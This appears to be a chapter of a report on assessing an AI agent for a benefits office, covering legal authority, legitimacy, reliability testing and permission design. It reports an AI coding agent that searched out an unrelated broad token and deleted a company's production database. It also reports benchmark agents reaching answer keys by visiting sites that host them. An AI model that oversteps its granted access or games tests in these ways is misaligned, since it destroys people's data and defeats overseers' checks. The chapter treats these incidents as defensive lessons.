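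On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban. The federal anti-hacking statute applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so the user is the one accessing Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the ruling depended heavily on the design. The browser runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers directly. A similar claim under Californian law failed for the same reason. In September, the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

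The user's permission was therefore enough to defeat the hacking claim at this stage, but it did not oblige Amazon to let the agent in. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) stresses that the opinion is narrow, because the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort. In comments on the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote confirming that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

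Amazon has since invoked those terms. On 20 September, it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions Amazon's customers have accepted. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing the company of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The Perplexity case is back in the district court, without a final judgment.

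Courts might treat other designs differently. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or intruder* (2026) describes the question as new to the courts and the answer as dependent on the facts presented. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what a supplier does for its users, and thinks a supplier that does enough could become the legally relevant actor, though nobody yet knows how much is enough. An agent that logs in from its supplier's servers with stored passwords looks more exposed to legal risk than Comet.

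None of this binds a benefits office, which has its own law to follow, but the office faces a similar problem. A claimant can sign a form allowing the city to check her earnings, but her consent does not determine whether the national agency accepts automated queries to its income register. The office also needs the agency's written agreement, naming the agent.

### Who adopted the rule

An organisation that automates decisions about loans or benefits still owes people written rules, reasons and appeals. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that such software replaces a bureaucracy, and that bureaucracies have these protections because individual officials are fallible. They therefore reject the comparison that defenders of automated decisions often make with a human decision-maker, who can also be biased and hard to understand.

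The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman distinguish two ways of being arbitrary. A decision-maker can apply a rule inconsistently, or can consistently apply a rule that has no good reason behind it, like a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Repeated test runs can reveal inconsistency, but no number of runs can show that a rule is baseless, so someone has to read the rule and ask what justifies it.

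Much depends on where the rule came from, and the chapter separates three forms of automation on that basis.

| Form of automation | Source of the rule | Example | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating an existing rule | Policymakers wrote it | Software that checks eligibility for a benefit | Programmers mistranslate the policy or fill its gaps themselves; no room for unforeseen facts |
| Copying past judgements | A model imitates earlier human decisions | Automatic essay grading | The model repeats old biases, or reaches similar results for bad reasons |
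| Learning a rule from data | A model finds patterns that predict a chosen outcome | Predicting who will commit another crime | The outcome is a poor stand-in for the real goal; predictions are often wrong |

Automating an existing rule can shift power to programmers without anyone noticing, even though it sounds like the safest option. Where a policy is vague, programmers have to decide what it means, and so make policy that nobody authorised them to make. Fixed forms also leave out facts. In one system for allocating carers, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

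The strongest objections concern rules learned from data. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) defines "predictive optimization" as the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions based on those predictions. Its example is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The paper argues that such systems share flaws that are hard to fix with better technology and that cancel out the promised benefits. It therefore treats any such system as illegitimate by default and expects the developer to show how it avoids the flaws. The published version from 2024, based on a review of 387 reports, articles and other sources, states the thesis differently, arguing that the problems cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms". A blog post about the paper, *AI cannot predict the future*,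 offers a rubric of 27 questions, based on seven criticisms, for testing a particular system.

The textbook chapter explains two of these flaws. The first is that police forces that want to predict crime usually predict arrests instead, because they have data on arrests, and arrests partly reflect where officers choose to look. The second is limited accuracy. Deployed models typically score between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, which the chapter says is little comfort to a family that loses a child to a mistaken prediction of abuse.

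Putting the burden of proof on the developer seems right when the stakes are high, because the developer has the data. But that is no reason to give rules written by people the benefit of the doubt. The chapter cites a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that American housing authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents and rarely explained why. To build a model, the authorities would at least have had to state what they were aiming for. The chapter does not object to all prediction, and treats credit card fraud detection as a case where little is at stake for the customer.

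Neither account was written with agents in mind, and neither exactly fits an agent that interprets written instructions. The benefits agent comes closest to automating an existing rule, because the city wrote the suspension policy. In ordinary software, though, a programmer interprets the policy once and writes that interpretation in code that others can read. The agent interprets the policy afresh in every case, so it may treat a 9 per cent rise in income as "significant" for one tenant but not for her neighbour. The office then loses some of the consistency that is the main attraction of automating a rule. But the agent can consider facts that have no box on a form, such as a note that the claimant is an amputee. The agent also resembles a system that imitates past judgements, since language models are trained on human writing, but nobody at the office chose the examples.

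The case against predictive optimization mostly does not apply to this agent, because whether a tenant earned too much in April is a question about the past. It would apply if the office asked the agent to pick out tenants likely to be overpaid next winter. The agent might then be worse than the systems Wang and colleagues criticise, because nobody would have trained its model for that task or measured how often its predictions were right.

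An assessor can check who made the rule by tracing each line of the agent's instructions to the adopted policy. Suppose the policy refers to a "significant change in income", and the instructions define that as a change of more than 10 per cent. If the supplier's engineer chose that figure, the engineer has set benefit policy. Even if the figure is sensible, an official with the authority to set benefit policy has to adopt it.

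### Whether people had a say, and whether a milder method would do

A rule can have a proper author and still lack the support of the people subject to it. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt argue that writers on automated decisions tend to confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with other qualities such as accuracy and efficiency. They turn instead to three ideas that philosophers use to justify state power: consent, public reason (justifying power by reasons that the people subject to it could accept) and democratic authorisation. Consent is a weak justification for a benefits office, for the reason already given. A council vote gives some democratic authorisation, though a majority can vote for a rule that treats a few people badly.

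Public reason helps with those few. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) turns a similar idea into a "Reasonable Endorsement Test", which an action passes only if everyone affected could reasonably accept the principles that allow it. An assessor can apply the test to the person the rule treats worst. A tenant with irregular shifts might accept the office checking her income, even with software, but she could reasonably refuse a rule that stops her rent money after one good month. The test's weakness is that the assessor has to imagine what people could accept. The office should therefore also ask tenants' groups, landlords and caseworkers before it adopts the rule, and record what it changed or why it changed nothing.

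The office should then compare the agent with realistic alternatives: a letter asking for payslips, a simple script that compares two figures, or an agent that reads only the files a script cannot settle. Doing nothing is too easy a comparison, since almost any system finds something. Cost is also a poor guide. The textbook chapter observes that organisations could often add safeguards to automated systems but resist doing so because the safeguards reduce the savings. The office should choose between methods before asking which data fields are necessary.

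### Is this an assessor's job?

One objection is that legislatures decide what the state may do and courts decide whether it has complied, while an assessor has no mandate to do either and may not be a lawyer. This objection has some merit. An assessor who blocked an agent because she thought the suspension rules were too harsh would be exceeding her authority.

But checking that someone with authority has approved a scheme is different from approving it. Auditors look for the right signature on a purchase without deciding whether the purchase was wise. Leaving the matter to courts can also let a flawed scheme continue, as happened with Robodebt. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against averaging, but the agency kept using it in other cases. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government acknowledged that checks and balances should have stopped the scheme long before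 the Federal Court did.

The assessor's power should be limited accordingly. She can halt the assessment if a legal power, a stated purpose or an authorised rule is missing, and she should send doubtful points of law to a lawyer outside the project. If the law clearly permits a rule that she considers unjust, she should report her concern to the people who can change the rule and continue with the assessment, even if she would rather the agent were not used.

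### The benefits office's answers

Suppose the office is in the EU and gives the assessor these answers:

| Question | What the office can show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power and lawful basis | A statute lets an officer suspend payments; the office uses the data for a public task | Passes for suspension proposals if caseworkers really decide; its lawyers must confirm the power for unapproved record updates |
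| Purpose | "Improving benefit administration" | Fails: too broad to rule anything out |
| Others who control the data | An agreement that lets staff query the income register | Fails until the national agency agrees to the agent's queries |
| Who adopted the rule | A council policy, plus a 10 per cent threshold from the supplier | Fails until an authorised official adopts or removes the threshold |
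| Affected people's say | Meetings with caseworkers only | Incomplete: no tenants or landlords |
| Less intrusive method | No comparison | Open |

The failures are ordinary, and the office could probably repair all three within weeks. It should not test the agent on live cases until they are fixed. Comparing the methods still requires some evidence, which the office could gather from closed cases if its lawful basis covers that use.

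Suppose a script that compares declared income with the register finds 360 of the 400 cases each month in which the agent would propose a suspension. To find the other 40, the agent opens 10,000 files that contain family details and some medical letters. It therefore opens 250 files for each extra proposal, and nobody has yet checked whether those proposals are right. On those figures, the office would struggle to justify letting the agent read every file to find suspensions. It could run the script first and give the agent only the cases where the two income figures conflict and the script cannot determine the reason.

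## Testing reliability

Once the benefits office has authority and a specific purpose for the task, the assessor can test how well the agent performs it. She should use closed cases in a copy of the office's systems, where a mistake cannot stop anyone's payment.

Rabanser and colleagues offer a procedure for testing reliability, adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers must show that equipment is dependable before anyone relies on it. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "safety" narrowly, to mean how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. The procedure covers ordinary variation and accidental faults, so attacks need separate tests. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, a blog post about the work, that they chose their metrics before running any experiments so that the results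 they expected could not influence the choice.

### Preparing test cases with correct answers

Errors in answer keys are common, and they cause correct runs to be scored as failures. In the τ-bench benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, looking up and changing their records under the company's rules. An outside team found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents were considerably more accurate on these than on the full set. Their stated confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

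Other benchmarks have similar problems. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 52.8 and 62.8 per cent in two benchmarks for database queries. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines 45 tasks that require agents to reproduce published research. It reports 15 errors and 20 tasks that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file. Most of these faults were hard to spot until agents became good enough to reach the affected steps.

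Agents can also find the answer key. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes results from Rabanser and colleagues, describes three leaks that the team closed in its test setup. One input file contained the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The benefits office faces the same risk because a closed housing file usually contains the caseworker's decision. The assessor must remove that decision, and everything filed after it, before the agent sees the case.

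Past decisions also make a poor answer key, because the office may have got them wrong. Two caseworkers should decide each test case independently, from the law and the evidence, and then resolve their disagreements. Ma and colleagues did much the same with their own benchmark, spending about 50 hours on each of its 17 datasets. Their 4,680 test runs cost $4,346 in total, so an office should expect to spend more on preparing the answers than on running the tests.

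### The six tests

The procedure consists of six tests, which the assessor can adapt to the benefits agent.

1. Run each case five times under identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness in the model's output wherever the supplier allowed it. Results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences and changing loads on the suppliers' servers. The office should use the settings that it will use in practice.
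2. Reword the instructions without changing their meaning. The researchers generated five versions of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The benefits agent's standing instructions rarely change, so the assessor should reword claimants' letters and caseworkers' notes too.
3. Make the tools fail. The researchers set a fault to occur in 20 per cent of tool calls. Most were timeouts, server errors or refused connections, and a few were incomplete or empty replies.
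4. Change the format of the data but not its content. In τ-bench, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and "flight_number" became "flightNumber". The income register might rename a field or reorder its dates after an upgrade.
5. Ask the agent after each case how confident it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. This is a crude method, but most deployers cannot see inside a supplier's model to find a better one.
6. Check the full record of each run for broken rules, and grade their severity. The rules for τ-bench include verifying the customer's identity and refunding the right amount. The benefits office would add its own, such as never proposing a suspension on the basis of averaged income. Whether the agent read more data than it needed is a separate test.

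The third test is milder than it sounds because, according to the published code, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of recovery. Only about 2 per cent of calls therefore end in a fault that the agent has to handle, and nine in ten of those faults come with an error message. The benefits office should worry more about faults without a message, because an empty reply from the income register could make a claimant appear to have no earnings. The assessor should inject many more faults of that kind.

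Agents can perform much worse under harsher conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* reports a 2026 test of 16 models on matched versions of the same tasks, with and without hazards in the agent's environment. The five strongest models succeeded on 92.9 per cent of the clean tasks but only 46.3 per cent of those with combined hazards. The ranking also changed. GPT-6 Astra was fifth on the clean tasks and first on the hazardous ones, so a buyer who had tested only under good conditions would have chosen a different model.

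The severity grades also need adjusting. Rabanser and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to score each fault from 0 to 10, then converted the scores into weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their instructions describe scores from 6 to 8 as high and give the exposure of personal data as an example, but the conversion counts those scores as medium. A leaked medical letter would therefore count half as much as a deleted database. The office should set its own weights and have people check a sample of the model's scores. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) found in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that the damage depends partly on permissions and backups, so the office should also grade each fault in the system as deployed.

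### Calculating the scores

Each of the four properties has a score between 0 and 1, with 1 the best. The main formulas are:

| Property | Formula | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes | Mean over all cases of (2*p* − 1)² | *p* is the share of a case's runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 | Calculated separately for wording, faults and formats |
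| Predictability | 1 − mean of (*c* − *y*)² | *c* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1; *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | 1 − (probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation) | Severity is the weight of the worst violation in a run |

The full consistency score also depends on whether the agent performs the same actions in the same order and uses similar amounts of time and money. An overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time could still do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent.

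Suppose that the assessor runs the benefits agent five times on each of 100 test cases, with these results:

| Cases | Correct runs out of five | *p* | (2*p* − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Accuracy is (70 × 1 + 20 × 0.8) ÷ 100, or 86 per cent. All five runs succeed on 70 per cent of the cases. Outcome consistency is (70 × 1 + 20 × 0.36 + 10 × 1) ÷ 100, or 0.872.

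If the test cases are typical, an accuracy of 86 per cent means about 1,400 mishandled cases a month. Around 1,000 of them would be cases that the agent always gets wrong. The office could send these to a caseworker if they shared a recognisable feature, such as income from self-employment. The other 400 errors would be scattered among 2,000 cases.

The ten cases that always fail add as much to the consistency score as ten that always succeed, so an agent that failed every run would score a perfect 1. If the supplier improved the agent so that it handled those ten cases correctly four times in five, accuracy would rise to 94 per cent but outcome consistency would fall to 0.808. The score is therefore useful only alongside accuracy and the share of cases in which every run succeeds. Assessors should also check which version of the formula they have. An early version mistakenly scored every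 case whose runs disagreed as zero, which would have produced 0.80 for the agent before the improvement.

An agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent on a case still has a 33 per cent chance of getting all five runs right, so some of the 70 apparently dependable cases are probably unstable.

More runs cannot make up for too few cases either. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation in an agent's behaviour from uncertainty in the estimate of its performance. The office has 500 runs but only 100 cases. If the assessor treated all the runs as independent, her 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy would be about 83 to 89 per cent, which is too narrow. Treating the case as the unit gives about 80 to 92 per cent.

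The predictability score has a different weakness. If the agent stated 86 per cent confidence on every case, it would score 0.88, because its confidence would exactly match its average success rate, which researchers call calibration. But a caseworker could not use that confidence to decide which cases to check, because it would be the same for every case. Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it is right. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination matters more than calibration for an office that wants to send doubtful cases to people.

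The safety score can also hide differences. Over 10,000 cases, an agent with 100 violations of the highest severity would score 0.99, and so would an agent with 400 of the lowest. The assessor should therefore report the frequency and severity of violations separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all its metrics separate in this way and sets minimum results before the runs begin.

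### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They ran each task five times.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools, and barely visible on GAIA, where it has more ways to go wrong. The benefits agent resembles a τ-bench agent in having five fixed tools, but it also has to interpret letters and other free text.

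Agents that solved a task on one run often failed it on another. They tended to choose the same types of action across runs but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Even on τ-bench, most models' stated confidence predicted failures no better than chance.

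Most agents handled faults and changed formats well, though this may be partly because the fault test was mild. They differed much more in how they handled rewording. Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common kind of violation, which is concerning for an agent that works on benefit payments.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. They ran each benchmark in a single harness, and the choice of harness can change results greatly. They used a language model to judge the violations. They also turned off randomness, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

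As of late November 2026, the newest models on Princeton University's tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The tracker has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, but *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested both on difficult programming tasks, with five runs each. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 would suit a programmer who can try several times and keep the version that works. The benefits office handles each case once and has no quick way to recognise the right answer, so GPT-6 Astra's consistency would be more useful there.

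Averages can hide this kind of variation. In the same test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable total score from run to run, yet its results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, because the changes cancelled out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same effect in 50 repeated tasks. Results changed on 18 to 46 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model, but the average score hardly changed. A claimant is affected only by the result in her own case, so if the agent wrongly proposes to suspend her payment, a correct result for a neighbour does not compensate her.

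### Agents working on real databases

Ma and colleagues interviewed staff at six companies that were developing data agents, then built a benchmark to test how well an agent writes its own database queries. It has 104 questions on 17 datasets across four widely used database systems. GAIA and τ-bench don't measure this ability, because GAIA tests general skills and τ-bench gives the agent ready-made functions for each operation.

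The researchers deliberately made the data as untidy as the companies' own. Every question requires more than one database. In 73 per cent of the questions, the same person or thing has differently formatted identifiers, such as "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another. In 84 per cent, the agent has to extract facts from free text. A city that keeps claimants' details in housing files and their earnings in a national register would face both problems.

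The best agent, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly in a single attempt, averaged across the datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 52 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 48 per cent. Even when agents needed only one success in five attempts, the best result was 70 per cent. No agent correctly answered any of the patent questions, where dates appeared in too many forms.

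When the agents answered wrongly, they had usually found the right data and then mishandled it. Of these wrong answers, 57 per cent involved a faulty calculation or program and 31 per cent a faulty plan, while only 11 per cent came from looking in the wrong place. These proportions are approximate, because a language model classified the errors and a human reviewer fully agreed with it in only 20 of 30 cases. One program that searched for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and recorded the wrong gender. It ran without an error and returned a plausible answer, so the benefits office cannot rely on error messages to catch such mistakes.

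The benchmark's scoring is probably too lenient, because it accepts any response that contains the correct answer, even if the response also contains false information. But the results probably understate how well an agent would handle a routine check of one claimant's income, because the benchmark's questions are harder and newer models would probably do better. The questions are all read-only, so the results don't measure how accurately an agent updates records. The office has to test that itself by comparing the whole record before and after each run. If the assessor checked only the income field, she would miss an address that the agent had overwritten by mistake.

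### How many cases are enough for rare failures

Average scores are a poor guide to rare but serious failures. For the benefits office, the most important of these is a wrongful suspension. The assessor should count every proposal that breaks the rules before caseworkers review any of them, because caseworkers might catch some and she needs to know how many reach review.

Suppose she tests 300 independent cases and finds no wrongful suspension. The true rate could still be about 1 per cent. If the rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 cases is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is 0.99 per cent, so 0.99 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound. A common shortcut puts the bound at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* cases without a failure. With 10,000 cases a month, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 100 wrongful suspensions, a quarter of the 400 the agent proposes.

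The true rate may be much lower, but a test can also find no errors by luck. If the agent wrongly proposed a suspension in one case out of 200, it would make 50 such proposals a month, and a test of 300 cases would still have a 22 per cent chance of finding none.

| Result of the test | 95 per cent upper bound | Possible wrongful suspensions in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No failure in 60 cases | 4.9 per cent | 490 |
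| No failure in 300 cases | 1 per cent | 100 |
| One failure in 300 cases | 1.6 per cent | 160 |
| No failure in 3,000 cases | 0.1 per cent | 10 |

These figures hold only if the cases are independent. Running 60 cases five times produces 300 runs, but the assessor should still use the first row of the table, because an agent that misreads a payslip once will often misread it again. Different cases can also be too similar. If 200 of the 300 claimants worked for the same employer, the test would mostly show how the agent reads that employer's payslips.

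The assessor can get a much tighter bound by choosing different cases. The agent proposes suspension in 4 per cent of cases, so a random sample of 300 would contain only about 12 proposals. She could run the agent on about 7,500 closed cases, collect the 300 or so suspension proposals, and have caseworkers check only those. If none was wrongful, the upper bound would be 1 per cent of proposals, or four a month. The caseworkers would still check about 300 results, but the agent would have to read many more files, and the office would need a lawful basis for that. The sample would also leave out cases where the agent should have proposed suspension but did not, so the assessor would need to check for those separately.

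The same caution applies to published scores. One agent in the study by Nadgir and colleagues succeeded on all 39 tasks, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy extended down to 91 per cent.

### Will better models make these tests redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the way agents fail still matters, because current agents are far from perfect. Some people expect reliability to follow automatically as models improve, since an agent that was always right would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully state complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this reasoning only for a perfect agent.

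The evidence on consistency supports the objection more than their summary suggests. In the tracker's table, the four most accurate agents have outcome consistency scores between 0.81 and 0.87. Ten of the other eleven score 0.73 or less. The exception scores 0.80 but fails more than four tasks in five, so much of its score comes from failing consistently. Nadgir and colleagues also found that more accurate agents were more consistent, though they compared only five. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that newer models usually solved harder tasks, and solved them more reliably, when they had plenty of computing time. Results will probably vary less from run to run as models improve, at least on tasks well within their ability.

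Agents have made less progress in recognising their own failures. The most accurate agent in the tracker's table is 80 per cent accurate but has a discrimination score of only 0.54. The five agents that Nadgir and colleagues compared succeeded in 93 per cent of runs but stated an average confidence of 32.1 per cent, and none was better than chance at identifying its failures. If an office sent every low-confidence case to a caseworker, caseworkers would have to review most cases, with no assurance that these included the ones the agent got wrong.

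Strong models can also decline more than weak ones when conditions deteriorate. In the test with environmental hazards, the five best models lost 46.7 percentage points and the five weakest lost 24.5, although the weakest started from lower scores. Long tasks add a further problem because small risks of error accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will complete a 20-step case without error only 82 per cent of the time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that larger models made fewer errors per step, but that none was perfect on any non-trivial task.

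In a blog post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They concede that a straight-line projection of recent progress would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they doubt that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before. Neither the projection nor their expectation has yet been confirmed.

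Even at 99.9 per cent reliability, the benefits agent would mishandle ten cases a month, and the office would need about 3,000 independent test cases without a failure to show that the agent had reached that level. A more reliable agent needs a larger test because rarer failures take more cases to find. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST, warns that newer models are not always more reliable and recommends retesting at regular intervals.

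A strong model justifies a different balance of tests. If a pilot shows that the agent nearly always repeats its results, the assessor can run most cases once or twice instead of five times and use the time saved to test more suspension proposals and faults that produce no error message.

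## Setting permissions and human approvals

An agent that does well in reliability tests will still fail sometimes, and its permissions determine how much damage a failure can do. If the benefits agent misreads a payslip, it may wrongly propose a suspension, but it cannot delete the housing files unless someone has given it an account with permission to delete them. The assessor therefore needs to know what authority the agent has, who granted it, and which system enforces the limits.

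### How an agent gets its authority

In a well-designed system, the agent goes through four steps to update a housing record:

1. The agent proves its identity. The office has registered it under its own name and with its own cryptographic key, separately from any caseworker.
2. The office delegates authority to the agent. If a caseworker started the task, the delegation names her too.
3. An authorisation server issues a token, a piece of signed data that states what the agent may do and until when. This one might let the agent read case 4127 and change three of its fields during the next 15 minutes.
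4. The housing database checks the token before it carries out each request, and refuses any request about another case.

Many organisations skip the first step. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes a common pattern of people sharing their own passwords with agents, so nobody can tell whether the person or the agent acted. At the benefits office, an agent using a caseworker's login could also approve its own proposals, because that login can approve suspensions. The same could happen if the agent ran on a caseworker's computer under her account.

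When an agent acts for a person, the database should allow only what both of them are permitted to do. For example, a trainee who may not open medical letters should not be able to learn their contents by asking the agent for a summary. If the agent runs overnight on a task that no caseworker started, it acts on the office's authority, and a named official should be accountable for what it does.

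Tokens need limits because most of them work for anyone who holds them. NIST warns that organisations often leave long-lived keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An expiry time of 15 minutes makes a stolen token much less useful. Organisations can also tie a token to the software that requested it, so that a thief can't use a copy.

Most of the necessary standards already exist. In NIST's February concept paper, Booth and colleagues list several for possible use in a project on agents:

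| Standard | What it does | Use in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives running software a cryptographic identity | Distinguishes the agent from caseworkers and other programs |
| OpenID Connect | Confirms who a user is | Confirms which caseworker started a task |
| OAuth | Issues tokens with stated permissions | Limits the agent to certain actions for a certain time |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Withdraws the agent's access everywhere when the office retires it |
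| NGAC | Applies access rules based on attributes of users and data | Blocks medical letters whatever folder they are in |

NIST has not yet turned this list into guidance on agents. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. A summary of the comments is available and a draft project description is still to come, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE). In September, NIST (2026) finalised more general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which an assessor can already apply to agents.

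The proposed project covers agents that an organisation runs itself and excludes those from untrusted sources. It would therefore apply to the benefits agent but not to an assistant that a claimant sends to the office's website. Booth and colleagues also ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict, but do not offer an answer. A white paper edited by South (2025) had already described access control and delegated authority for highly autonomous agents as unsettled.

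### Why a database rule is stronger than a prompt

The office could write "never delete a housing file" in the agent's instructions, or it could give the agent a database account that has no right to delete. Even if the instruction worked so well that the model proposed a deletion in only one case in 10,000, an office with 10,000 independent cases a month would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one such proposal each month. With the restricted account, the database would block any deletion the model proposed.

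A written prohibition also covers only the actions its author thought of, whereas database permissions block any action that nobody has granted. The office could allow the agent to read only selected columns of the file for the current case, and to change only the income, address and household fields. It could also set the database to keep the old value of each field so that staff can undo mistakes.

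These limits need protection from the agent. If its account can change permissions, or it can edit the harness's configuration, the limits again depend on the model's behaviour.

The database can reject an income of minus £400, but it will accept a weekly wage in the monthly field if the number looks plausible. It also cannot determine whether a change in income is "significant" under the suspension policy. Guidance on these judgements belongs in the instructions.

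The assessor should test each permission limit without the model. If the agent declines a request to delete a database record, the refusal may have come from the model rather than the permissions, and the supplier's next model may behave differently. An engineer should use the agent's credential to send the forbidden request directly to a copy of the database. The engineer should also search everything the agent can read for other passwords and tokens, because the agent could use any it finds.

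### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, discovered this in April 2026. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April. The company's founder posted a first-hand account the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its own account a few days later (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

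The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. It was long-lived and had Railway's broadest scope, which covered everything in the account, so its holder could also delete volumes. Crane had not known this, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice of scope obvious.

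The backups seemed to have disappeared too. Crane pointed out that, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect cars. In a message reproduced by Tom's Hardware, Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

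Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether narrower tokens existed. Crane wrote that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that PocketOS could have limited a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Both may be partly right, because those limits restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. The only finer permissions on Abdelwahab's list belong to a login system for outside apps. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database.

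| Control | In place on 24 April? | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety rules in the agent's instructions | Yes | No |
| Token limited to the staging environment | Available but not used | Yes, if domain work did not need production access |
| Token limited to domain changes | Apparently not available | Yes |
| Sandbox that hides files unrelated to the task | No | Yes, by keeping the token out of reach |
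| 48-hour delay before deletion | Only in Railway's dashboard | No, but PocketOS could have cancelled it |
| Separate offsite backups | Yes, at Railway | No, but they made recovery possible |

A token that Railway's system restricted to domain changes would have prevented the loss most directly. This restriction would have worked wherever the token was stored and whatever the agent was trying to fix. Railway apparently did not offer such tokens, so PocketOS's best option was to keep its token where the agent could not read it.

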